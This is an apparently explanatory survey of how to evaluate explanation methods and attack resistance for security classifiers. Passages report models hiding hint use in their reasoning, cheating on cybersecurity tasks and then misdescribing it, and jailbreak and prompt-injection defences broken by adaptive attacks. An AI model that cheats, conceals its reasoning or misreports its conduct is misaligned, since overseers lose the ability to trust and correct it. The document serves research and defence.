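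Training a model to produce good explanations can change its explanations without changing how it makes decisions. Some developers penalise a model during training when its explanation differs from the one an expert would give. Noppel and Wressnegger point out that this closely resembles an attack that manipulates a model's explanations. Suppose a vendor penalises its detector for giving weight to creation dates, and the date's score in the explanation falls to zero. The detector may have stopped using the date, or it may still use the date without the explanation showing it. Rescanning files with altered dates would help to distinguish the two cases.

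### XSEC, a model that explains itself

A model that produces its explanation while reaching its verdict leaves no separate explanation method for an attacker to exploit. *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues, 2026) presents such a model, XSEC, for security data. XSEC learns ten prototypes for each class, each representing a typical pattern in a small group of features. For a new file, it measures how closely the relevant features match each prototype and bases its verdict only on these similarity scores. The explanation lists the features belonging to the predicted class's closest prototypes, with more weight for closer matches.

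The explanation and the verdict therefore share a calculation, but part of it is still opaque. A neural network converts each group of features into the numbers that XSEC compares with a prototype. The explanation shows which features went into the network, but not how the network combined them.

XSEC averaged 97.33% accuracy over five tasks, including the detection of malicious PDF files, phishing websites and network attacks. On each task, it was at most about 2.6 percentage points less accurate than the best ordinary model. It wrongly flagged 0.70% of harmless PDFs, compared with 0.10% for an ordinary neural network. In the organisation with 99,900 harmless files a day, that would be about 700 false alarms a day instead of 100. This estimate is rough because the test set had only about 1,000 harmless PDFs, of which XSEC wrongly flagged seven and the neural network flagged one.

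Shreekumar and colleagues tested attacks only on the phishing data. With the largest modifications they allowed, a one-step attack changed XSEC's verdict on 46.95% of examples, and a repeated attack changed it on 52.15%. For ProtoPNet, an older model that also uses prototypes, the figures were 41.45% and 84.15%.

They then tried to change the explanation while keeping the verdict, which stayed the same in more than 99% of cases. To compare the explanations from before and after the attack, they used cosine similarity, which is 1 when all the scores keep their proportions. The similarity was 0.754 for XSEC's explanations and 0.131 for LIME's.

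This comparison probably makes XSEC look better than it is. LIME's explanations vary at random even without an attack, and on the same phishing data two runs agreed on only 56% of the ten most important features. Some of LIME's low score may come from this variation. XSEC can also produce fewer different explanations, because it uses the same groups of features for every file, and this makes its explanations more stable whether or not they are good. If an explanation draws on the three closest of ten prototypes, each class has only 120 possible combinations, though the weights can vary.

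Shreekumar and colleagues also report that XSEC's explanations are 100% stable, but this means only that the same model gives the same explanation each time for the same input. Gradient-based methods also scored 100%, even though attackers have been forging their explanations since 2019. The researchers tested XSEC's explanations against a modified version of an existing attack, and they acknowledge that their results do not establish robustness against adaptive attacks.

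A self-explaining design also doesn't protect a customer from the vendor. If XSEC ran on the vendor's servers, the vendor could show explanations from XSEC but take verdicts from a different model. A customer who runs the model on its own computers can confirm that both come from the same calculation, but the vendor could have planted a backdoor in the model before delivery. Noppel lists one attack on self-explaining models that manipulates the model itself.

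## Measuring the quality of an explanation

Testers can measure a malware detector's accuracy because they know which of their test files are malicious. They have no set of correct explanations to compare the detector's explanations against. The true reason for a verdict lies in the detector's calculations, and people need explanations because those calculations are hard to read.

Experts cannot establish whether an explanation is correct just by judging whether it looks right. If an attribution gives its highest score to a file's creation date, either the detector relies on the date or the attribution is wrong, and Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues point out in *Unifying VXAI* (2025) that people cannot tell which by looking. A sensible-looking attribution is ambiguous too, because a faulty explanation method may have given a sensible reason for a faulty detector's verdict. Researchers therefore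 mostly test explanations indirectly, for example by changing the features that an explanation ranks highest and recording how the model's output changes.

### Six criteria for security

*Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) is an early benchmark for security. It tested six explanation methods on four neural networks, each with only four to six layers. Two of the networks detected Android malware, one detected malicious PDF files and one detected vulnerabilities in source code.

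Three of the methods need access to the network's internals: the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Integrated Gradients changes the input in small steps from a baseline (often all zeros) to the real one, and multiplies each feature's average slope by how much that feature changed. For the toy file that scored 90, this gives 35 for packing and 45 for memory-writing, which splits the shared 50 points evenly instead of counting them twice. LRP works backwards from the output, dividing the score among the units of each layer so that the total stays the same.

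LIME, SHAP and LEMNA only need to query the system. LEMNA, designed for security data, works much like LIME but fits a mixture of linear models.

The first criterion, descriptive accuracy, measures how much of the original verdict survives when testers delete the top-ranked features:

DA<sub>k</sub> = *f*<sub>c</sub>(*x* with its *k* top-ranked features set to 0)

Here *f*<sub>c</sub> is the network's score for the class it originally predicted. If an explanation identifies the features that matter, this score falls quickly as *k* grows. Warnecke and colleagues summarised the fall by the area under the curve, so lower values are better.

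Descriptive sparsity measures whether an explanation concentrates on a few features. Testers rescale the attribution's scores to run from −1 to 1 and calculate the share that lies within a distance *r* of zero:

MAZ(*r*) = ∫ *h*(*t*) d*t*, from −*r* to *r*

where *h* is the distribution of the rescaled scores and MAZ stands for "mass around zero". A larger area under this curve means a sparser explanation. For one malicious Android app, LRP gave 14 features a score above 0.2, while LEMNA gave 2,048, far more than an analyst could examine.

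The other four criteria matter especially in security. An explanation method is complete if it produces a usable explanation for every possible input, and efficient if analysts don't have to wait for it. It is robust if an attacker cannot separate the explanation from the verdict. It is stable if repeated runs on the same input give nearly the same top features. If *T*₁ and *T*₂ are the sets of top *k* features from two runs, the stability score is the fraction they share, |*T*₁ ∩ *T*₂| / *k*.

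| Method | Area under the deletion curve (lower is better) | Sparsity (higher is better) | Overlap between runs | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.431 | 0.886 | 1 | 0.3 |
| LRP | 0.454 | 0.873 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Gradient | 0.600 | 0.867 | 1 | 0.005 |
| LIME | 0.582 | 0.772 | 0.353 | 0.2 |
| LEMNA | 0.702 | 0.612 | 0.289 | 180 |
| SHAP | 0.823 | 0.757 | 0.279 | 4.8 |

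These are averages over the four systems. Warnecke and colleagues recommended Integrated Gradients and LRP, or LIME for people without access to the network. LIME slightly beat Integrated Gradients on the deletion test for source code (0.571 against 0.574). SHAP's poor result may be due more to the sampling than to Shapley values, since two runs on the same input shared fewer than three of their top ten features on average.

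Completeness was a problem for all three query-only methods. They learn from altered copies of an input, and they need some of those copies to get the opposite verdict. On one of the Android detectors, random changes to a harmless app rarely made it look malicious. Only 31% of harmless apps had at least 5% of their copies flagged, and for one app SHAP returned only zeros. This could hamper an investigation after a breach, because malware that got through has a "harmless" verdict, the kind that was hardest to explain.

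Warnecke and colleagues based their robustness ratings on published attacks rather than measuring robustness in the benchmark. They rated all six methods weak, but noted that those attacks would need more work to succeed on programs, where a careless change breaks the code.

### What a deletion test can miss

Descriptive accuracy is a deletion test. In the simplest version, testers remove one feature at a time. Suppose a model's score is 3*a* + 2*b* + 0*c* and all three inputs equal 1, so the score is 5. Setting *a* to 0 lowers the score by 3, setting *b* to 0 lowers it by 2, and setting *c* to 0 changes nothing. These drops match the inputs' influence exactly.

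Now suppose the score is max(*a*, *b*), the larger of the two inputs, and both are 1. If testers remove *a*, the score is still 1 because *b* remains, so the test wrongly rates *a* as irrelevant. It wrongly rates *b* as irrelevant for the same reason. The score drops only if they remove both. Testing every pair of features would catch this case, but 1,000 features make 499,500 pairs, and a file may contain three or more signs of the same behaviour, which pair tests would miss.

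The 2019 benchmark removed top features cumulatively, which reveals redundant features if the explanation ranks them all near the top. But a cumulative test uses only the order of the features. For the toy file, the gradient, LIME and SHAP all rank memory-writing first, packing second and the signature last. Deleting features in that order lowers the file's score from 90 to 20 and then to 10, so all three methods get the same result. Yet the scores they give packing range from 30 to 60, and they differ in the sign of the signature's score.

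Deletion also creates inputs unlike any in the training data. If testers set an Android app's features to zero, they may produce an app that contacts a web address but lacks permission to use the internet. The network's score may then fall because the input is strange, not because the deleted feature mattered. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) stayed closer to real data by replacing image regions with blurred copies, but malware has no obvious equivalent of blurring.

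Another remedy, called Remove and Retrain, is to train a new model without the top-ranked features, so that inputs lacking them resemble its training data. But the new model may rely on different features from the original. If *a* and *b* carry the same information, a detector retrained without *a* can use *b* and lose no accuracy, even if the original relied entirely on *a*. The test therefore shows whether a feature carries information that the rest of the data lacks, not whether the deployed detector used it.

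Later work has made this difference less clear. Arreche and Abdallah (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of DNN-based White-Box Explainable AI Methods in Network Security*, adapted the six criteria to intrusion detection, but they measure descriptive accuracy by removing the top features during training as well as testing, so their figures for it are not comparable with those from 2019. They also report high robustness for Integrated Gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT, a method related to LRP. However, they tested this by adapting other researchers' attack on LIME and SHAP, so the result may not hold against an attacker who targets gradients.

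### An intrusion-alert study and a catalogue of metrics

The best explanation method in one study can be the worst in another. *Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification* (Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues, 2025) used 60 days of alerts from Tallinn University of Technology to train a neural network to separate important alerts from irrelevant ones. The study then compared four explanation methods on 2,000 alerts.

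Their main measure of faithfulness deletes random sets of features. For each set *B*, testers add up the attribution's scores for the features in *B* and record how far the output falls when they replace those features with baseline values. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two quantities:

corr( Σ<sub>i∈B</sub> *g*<sub>i</sub> , *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*<sub>B</sub>) )

where *g*<sub>i</sub> is the score of feature *i*, and *x*<sub>B</sub> is the input after the replacement. DeepLIFT averaged 0.76, LIME 0.42, SHAP 0.40 and Integrated Gradients only 0.18. On a second measure of faithfulness, which adds features in order of importance, Integrated Gradients came a close second to DeepLIFT (74% against 78%). The network, the data and the tests all differed from those of 2019, so neither study shows which method would suit another detector.

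The result can also depend on how many inputs testers delete at a time. For max(*a*, *b*) with an irrelevant third input *c*, a reasonable attribution is 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The correlation is 1 if testers delete two inputs at a time, but undefined if they delete one at a time, because the output then never changes.

Kalakoti and colleagues also measured what they called reliability, meaning agreement with five features that the university's analysts considered important. DeepLIFT did best again, and they took the overlap as validation. However, this overlap measures plausibility rather than accuracy. If the network has learned to ignore the analysts' features, an accurate explanation will score badly.

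One of their reliability figures has a more basic fault. The figure is the share of the total attribution that falls on the analysts' features, so it should lie between 0 and 1, but for DeepLIFT it averaged 0.78 with a standard deviation of 25. Positive and negative scores probably cancelled in the total. For example, if the analysts' features score 5 together and the rest score −4.9, the total is 0.1 and the "share" is 5 ÷ 0.1 = 50.

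Comparison with a supposed correct answer is nevertheless the most common approach. Dembinsky and colleagues sorted evaluation metrics from 362 publications into 41 groups, and the group for this approach had the most sources, 119. They warn that when people supply the answers, such metrics tend to favor plausible explanations. For example, the PDF detector in the 2019 benchmark relied partly on how many US-letter-sized boxes a document contained. A faithful explanation would include this, but no analyst would have listed it as a correct reason.

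Testers can instead build a model whose workings they know, such as the toy detector, and check whether an explanation method recovers those workings. However, success on a simple model doesn't guarantee success on a large one.

The catalogue found little agreement on how to measure faithfulness, and few metrics with a threshold for a good score. It did not test the metrics against one another. It recommends comparing any score with that of a random explanation, which at least shows whether a method does better than chance.

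### Randomisation checks

A less demanding test is whether an explanation depends on the model at all. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two such tests for saliency maps, which show how much each pixel influenced an image classifier. The first replaces the network's learned parameters with random numbers. The second trains a new network on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them. If the saliency map hardly changes, it cannot be explaining what the original network learned.

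Guided Backpropagation was one of two methods that failed. It computes a version of the gradient that discards negative values during the backward pass through the network. Its maps looked convincing even after every parameter was random, because they mostly traced the edges of objects. A simple edge detector, which uses no classifier, produced similar pictures. Plain gradients passed. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after much of the network had become random, but the signs of the scores changed almost at once.

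*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later weakened these conclusions by finding that the results depend on the task. On specially designed images containing several objects, plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both passed, so the check gave no reason to prefer either.

Binder and colleagues identified two further problems with the check. It rewards explanations for changing, so a program that prints random numbers scores extremely well. And when testers randomise only a network's upper layers, the lower layers still determine which parts of the image reach them. If the lower layers filter out the surface of a lake, a faithful explanation should leave it out both before and after randomisation. In their own occlusion test, a form of deletion, Guided Backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients.

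Researchers were still using the check in 2025, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*. It can expose an explanation that is unrelated to the model, but passing it is weak evidence of faithfulness, and researchers should investigate a failure before discarding the explanation method.

### When explanation methods disagree

An analyst could run several explanation methods and see whether they agree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method for the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed.

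The simplest of the paper's six measures is the share of top features that two explanations have in common, the same formula that the 2019 benchmark used for stability. Stricter versions also require each shared feature to have the same rank or the same sign. For the toy file's three features, the gradient and SHAP agree completely on features and ranks. Their sign agreement is two thirds, because the missing signature scores −10 under the gradient and 5 under SHAP.

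On a classifier of news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top features. Agreement also depended on whether the methods explained images by large patches or by individual pixels. LIME's and SHAP's rankings of patches had a correlation of 0.90. For pixels, the correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, was 0.001.

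Krishna and colleagues then showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they may apply to different questions, as with the toy file's signature. An analyst who knows which question she is asking can often choose a method to suit it. Agreement between methods doesn't prove that their explanations are faithful, since related methods can share the same fault.

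### Impossibility theorems for attribution

Some explanation methods cannot answer certain questions even when their calculations are exact. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers a user who wants to know how changing one feature would affect a model's output, such as whether making a file slightly larger would raise or lower its suspicion score.

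The theorems cover attribution methods with two properties. First, the scores must add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over some baseline inputs. The paper calls this completeness, but this is unrelated to the completeness in the 2019 benchmark. Second, if a model simply adds up separate effects of its features, each feature must get the score it would get on its own. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

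Two detectors that use only one feature, file size, show the difficulty. The baseline is a file of 0 megabytes, and the file being explained is 1 megabyte. Detector A's score rises by 10 points per megabyte. Detector B's score climbs from 0 to 12 at 0.8 megabytes and then falls by 10 points per megabyte. Both detectors give 0 at the baseline and 10 for the file, so any complete method must attribute 10 points to file size for both. But making the file slightly larger raises A's score and lowers B's, and the user can't tell from the attribution which detector they have.

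The main theorem extends this to models with many features. Suppose a user tries to tell two kinds of local behaviour apart, such as rising and falling, from the attribution alone. Sensitivity is the probability of recognising the second kind when it is present, specificity is the probability of recognising the first, and both refer to the worst case over all the models considered. Then

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

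A coin toss already achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so in the worst case the attribution is no better than guessing.

The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that the baseline includes values outside the range that interests the user. It also assumes that the family of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour in that range with piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size usually meet this condition, but linear models do not. The theorem doesn't directly cover yes-or-no features like the toy detector's, although Bilodeau and colleagues say that a similar proof works for features with more than a few distinct values.

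A worst case might be rare in practice, so they also ran experiments on eight datasets, with ten networks for each. SHAP and Integrated Gradients predicted whether increasing a feature would raise the output about as well as random guessing. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did better on tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

SHAP's scores are still correct as averages over feature orders and baseline files, but they don't show how small changes to a file affect the model's output. To find that out, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model directly, as a designer does when rescanning files with altered dates.

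### Does written reasoning mention what changed the answer?

Language models usually explain themselves in words, so testers cannot delete the top-ranked features. Instead, they add something that may influence the model's answer and check whether the model reports it. They ask the same question with and without a hint, such as a note suggesting a particular answer. If the model switches to the suggested answer, the hint probably influenced it. The testers then read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, and count how often it mentions the hint.

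Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models often followed hints without mentioning them. In 2025 Chen and colleagues extended the test to models trained to reason at length before answering and, according to *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), found that these models also rarely mention hints that influence them. For a model that reviews suspicious files, the hint might be a claim in a code comment that the vendor has approved the program.

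A hint test can show that an explanation omits a cause of the answer, but only if testers planted that cause. Other experiments change the reasoning text and check whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model may not have needed the reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task well. It also cites a 2026 study by Boppana and colleagues, in which models kept writing long after settling on an answer. These findings give more reason to doubt a long explanation of an easy verdict than the reasoning behind a hard one.

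The model's internal activity can reveal a hint's influence earlier than the text does. In 2026 Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity, to predict whether the model would use a hint. Probes applied before the model had written anything did as well as a language model that read the entire chain of thought, and probes applied afterwards did better. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) translates internal activity into words at each step and trains a classifier on the result to detect unfaithful reasoning. Such a classifier still has to learn from examples that somebody has judged faithful or unfaithful, and there is no answer key for checking those judgements.

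Training can make a model's reasoning less complete. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a model trained on arithmetic problems with hints, 75% of which were correct, so it could score about 75% by copying them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, the model increasingly followed wrong hints but seldom mentioned them. Each of four changes to the training method substantially increased how often it mentioned them.

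Newer models can also alter their written reasoning when told to. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra did so in 60.9% of cases with reasoning of medium length, compared with 16.1% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. This ability is not evidence of routine deception, but it gives testers less reason to treat the written reasoning as an unguarded record.

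The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found a similar trend. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) defines monitorability as the extent to which monitors can catch a system misbehaving. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tested leading models before release and found that many of the properties monitorability depends on were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

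Asking a model about its conduct afterwards is no substitute for reading its reasoning. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports on AISI tests in which models cheated on cybersecurity tasks. When asked about the cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time and often claimed that prohibited actions were permitted.

### High scores without faithfulness

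Training a model to mention hints could produce one that adds "the hint may have influenced me" to every answer. Its mention rate would be 100%, but the sentence would carry no information. Testers can catch this by also counting mentions when the hint made no difference. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* uses several other measures, including how uncertain the answer remains after someone has read the reasoning. Used alone, that measure could reward a text that merely states the answer.

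Dembinsky and colleagues relate this problem to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. They observe that some methods for producing counterfactuals are built to maximise the same qualities that testers later measure. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement between explanation methods a training objective. This training might produce a simpler model that is easier to explain, or it might bring two methods closer together without making either more faithful. The agreement score cannot distinguish these outcomes.

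A vendor can make its explanations look good without retraining a model, by choosing which result to advertise. In the Tallinn study, Integrated Gradients had the lowest faithfulness correlation of the four methods but the most concise explanations, so a vendor using it could truthfully advertise "the most concise explanations of four leading methods". To prevent this, a buyer can choose the metric, deletion rule and test files before seeing any scores.

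A dishonest vendor could also cheat during the test. Warnecke and colleagues describe an attack by Slack and colleagues on LIME and SHAP, which depend on altered copies of an input. These copies look so unlike real data that a model can recognise them and produce different outputs for them. A detector could defeat a deletion test in the same way, by recognising inputs with zeroed features and lowering its score whenever a feature named in the explanation was missing. Testers can make this harder by editing real programs instead of lists of features. If they unpack a working file, remove its signature and submit the result as an ordinary upload, the detector has much less to distinguish the test from normal use.

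## Measuring resistance to attack

Resistance to attack is easier to score than the quality of an explanation, because a malicious file either gets past the detector or doesn't. Choosing which files to test is the hard part. Ordinary accuracy is an average over the testers' files, but an attacker sends the file most likely to get through, so testers have to look for the worst case.

### Robust accuracy

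Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the worst permitted change. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, defines the opposite quantity, robust risk:

*R*(ε) = E[ max over *x*′ with *d*(*x*, *x*′) ≤ ε of 1{*f*(*x*′) ≠ *y*} ]

Here *x* is an input whose correct class is *y*, *f* is the classifier, *d* measures distance and ε is the largest permitted change. The expression 1{…} equals 1 if the classifier is wrong and 0 if it is right. The maximum is taken over all permitted versions of each input, so it reflects the most damaging one, and E averages over inputs. Robust accuracy is 1 − *R*(ε), which can't exceed ordinary accuracy because the unchanged input is among the permitted versions.

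Robust accuracy is based on the worst-case change to each file, but it is still an average over files, so an attacker with several unrelated programs can send whichever one gets past the model.

### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Testers can rarely try every permitted change. If a file has 1,000 yes-or-no features and an attacker may flip any ten, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ combinations. Testers therefore run an attack, which searches for changes that work, and count the files for which it finds none.

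Suppose a detector classifies 950 of 1,000 files correctly. One attack changes the files so that the detector misclassifies 200 of those 950, leaving 75% of all files correctly classified. A stronger attack on the same detector causes errors on those 200 and 300 more, leaving 45%. The detector's robust accuracy is therefore at most 45%. It may be lower, because a third attack might find harmful changes that the first two missed.

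Papers on malware often report the attack success rate instead, which is the share of detected malware that an attack gets past the detector. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) warns that this figure is misleading when detectors catch different files before the attack. For example, if one detector catches 990 of 1,000 malicious files and an attack gets 297 of those through, the success rate is 30%. If another catches only the 600 most obvious files and the attack gets 60 of those through, the rate is 10%. The first detector still stops more files under attack, 693 compared with 540, even though its attack success rate is three times as high. The paper's remedy is to attack only files that every detector catches. Robust accuracy avoids the problem by counting the original misses as failures.

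### What repetition does

A success rate per try means little without the number of tries, as the example of the malware author with 300 disguises showed. If one try in 10,000 succeeds, an attacker who makes 50,000 independent tries has about a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰). A tester who stopped after 900 tries would have a 91% chance of seeing no success.

*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) reports that an attacking program sent 900 queries to the language model Claude Sonnet 5 and never got past it. If the queries had been independent, this would be good evidence that fewer than about one in 300 succeed, but it could not rule out a success rate of one in 10,000. The program also didn't know the text of the defence, and an attacker that knew it might have done better. Against another model, GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that had worked stopped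 working in later tests, and the researchers could not establish why. A result for a model that runs on its provider's servers may therefore hold only for the date of the test.

Real attempts are seldom independent. If all of an attacker's disguises leave the same telltale code in place, they may fail together. But attackers also learn from failures, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed.

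### Defences that fell to adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it targets. Testers who don't use one learn only whether the defence stops attacks designed for other targets.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, re-tested nine defences for image classifiers that a leading conference had just accepted. Many attacks search for adversarial examples by following the model's gradient. Seven of the defences made the gradient useless as a guide but did not remove the adversarial examples. The researchers circumvented six of these completely and one partly, while staying within the designers' limits on how much an image could be changed. On their own, five of the seven had an accuracy of 5% or less under attack. The other two defences used adversarial training. The better of them kept 47% accuracy,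 and its designers' claims held up.

Athalye and colleagues also listed signs of a faulty test. An attack that may change a picture without limit should always succeed, since it could replace the picture with a different one. If it sometimes fails, the attack is faulty and the test does not measure the strength of the defence. Another sign is that random changes succeed where a gradient attack fails.

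Designers responded by running adaptive attacks themselves. Almost none did so in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020, according to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020). The researchers re-tested 13 newer defences, chosen to cover a variety of ideas rather than because they looked weak. They circumvented all 13, mostly reducing accuracy to that of an undefended model. Their attacks were simpler than the designers' own. Designers had often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without working out what would defeat theirs.

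In the newest large re-test, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) bypassed all 12 of the language-model defences it examined. Some were defences against jailbreaks, in which users try to get a model to produce content its developer prohibits. Others were against prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in text the model reads. Attack success rates were above 90% for most of the defences, although the original papers had mostly reported rates near zero. Two defences that tried to keep a model focused on its user's request had let through as few as 1% of a fixed set of attacks. An adaptive search got past both more than 95% of the time, and people in a public contest found 265 ways past one and 178 past the other.

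Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers ample computing power to test whether each defence could be broken, not how much computing power that would take. They argue that a defence is not secure if a day's work on rented hardware can break it. That is fair when attackers have a lot to gain, but a company facing only casual attackers would also want to know how much computing power an attack requires.

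The evidence is mixed. In *AgentDyn* (2026), hand-made adaptive attacks on three newer models succeeded in only 2.1% to 5.6% of cases, and the paper concludes that attacks now lag behind defences. But those low rates may partly reflect weak attacks. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), an existing attack on a defended Gemini model succeeded in 2 of 80 scenarios, while the researchers' own attack succeeded in 6, with at most 25 queries each. Measured resistance also fell as the attacking models got stronger.

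AI is also reducing the work needed for adaptive testing. Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that nobody could automate it. Five years later, AI agents working alone broke 37% of the real published defences in *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), and agents have become far more capable since. In *Claudini*, a paper from March 2026, an AI agent invented attack algorithms that beat one defence every time, compared with 56% of the time for the best earlier algorithm. A vendor can run such agents against its own detector before release, but a malware author with a copy of the detector can also use them to attack it.

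### Why published results are hard to compare

Writing for NIST in 2025, Vassilev and colleagues call results in this field "routinely incomparable" because papers rely on different assumptions and methods and there are few reliable benchmarks. If one vendor reports 80% robust accuracy against attackers who can change five features, and another reports 70% against attackers who can change 50 and have a copy of the model, the figures don't show which detector is better. Nasr and colleagues' 12 results can't be ranked either, because they tested each defence on the benchmark its designers had used.

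Vassilev and colleagues want people who propose a defence to also try to break it, and to consider attacks that nobody has yet used. They acknowledge that this is difficult and slow, which is why so many evaluations are weak. Defences that check an agent's actions before it carries them out still had no standard tests in June 2026, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026).

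A standard set of attacks would make results comparable, but the scores could still be wrong. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) explains that the usual automated attacks make image classifiers look more robust than they are if the classifiers have an extra dummy class that absorbs altered pictures. The attacks stop as soon as a picture lands in that class, even though this does the defender no harm. Details unrelated to the attack can matter as much. In *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a filter for a language model had a significant benefit in three of four test settings or in none, depending on which text the testers put in one internal field.

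NIST still considers adversarial testing worthwhile, because it can close off many routes of attack and make an attack take more effort than some attackers will put in. It advises organisations that delegate important decisions to a model not to rely on testing alone. One theoretical result it cites is that if a language model has any probability of behaving in an unwanted way, some prompt can trigger that behaviour.

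### Certificates for predictions

A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no change within a stated distance alters the model's prediction for a given input. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs for which the prediction is both correct and certified, and it is a lower bound on robust accuracy. If 300 of the 1,000 files in the earlier example met both conditions, the detector's robust accuracy would be between 30% and 45%.

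Randomised smoothing, which an earlier section applied to explanations, can certify predictions. It classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that this answer cannot change if an attacker moves the input by less than

*R* = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(*p*<sub>A</sub>) − Φ⁻¹(*p*<sub>B</sub>))

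where *p*<sub>A</sub> is the probability of the most common class, *p*<sub>B</sub> is that of the runner-up, and σ and Φ⁻¹ mean the same as in the certificate for explanations. With σ = 0.5, *p*<sub>A</sub> = 0.9 and *p*<sub>B</sub> = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. No larger radius is possible for someone who knows only these probabilities. As with explanations, the guarantee relies on samples, so it isn't quite certain.

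The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values, each of which runs from 0 to 1. A distance of 1 allows an attacker to turn one black pixel white or to change 1,000 pixels by 8 steps out of 255. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the best results at each radius were:

| Radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
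| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

More noise can certify larger changes, but it also makes the pictures harder to recognise, another of the trade-offs between accuracy and robustness.

*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) measures an attack on a program by the number of bytes inserted, deleted or replaced, because image distances make little sense when inserting one byte shifts all the later ones. The method makes many copies of a file, randomly deletes most of the bytes in each, classifies the shortened copies and takes a majority vote. An altered byte can affect only the copies in which it survives. Suppose each byte has a 99.5% chance of deletion. If an attacker replaces 128 bytes, all of them are deleted from about 53% of the copies, so the attacker can influence at most 47% of the vote. If 98% of the copies were classified as malicious before the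 attack, a majority still would be afterwards.

On a well-known malware detector, the method reached a certified accuracy of 91% for edits of up to 128 bytes. The guarantee covers any attack within that limit, but the limit is small compared with the thousands of bytes an attacker may be able to append. Each certificate also takes about 1,000 runs of the model, which comes to about 100 million runs a day for the organisation that screens 100,000 files a day.

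### Attacks outside the stated distance

A certificate covers only the kinds of changes specified in it. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees changes almost every pixel, so the result lies far outside the certified radius, even though a person sees the same scene. Packing a program likewise changes most of its bytes without changing what it does. Certificates for predictions also don't usually cover backdoors or theft of the model.

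Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, add that a certificate guarantees only that a prediction will stay the same, not that it is correct. Testers know the right answers, so they can leave out wrong predictions, but nobody knows the right answer for a new file. If an attacker has disguised a malicious file so well that the model classifies it as harmless with high confidence, the model may certify that wrong prediction. Cullen and colleagues also warn that attackers can use certificates to learn where not to search, and recommend showing them only to people with trusted access.

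A guarantee can be more useful if its limits match what attackers do. Malware authors often add harmless-looking content to a program, because removing code may break it. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) presents MalSets, an Android malware detector whose suspicion score cannot fall when someone adds features to an app. MalSets converts each feature into a list of numbers and keeps only the largest value in each position across all features. New features can raise these values but not lower them, and the final step never lowers the score when a value rises. The guarantee holds however much content an attacker adds.

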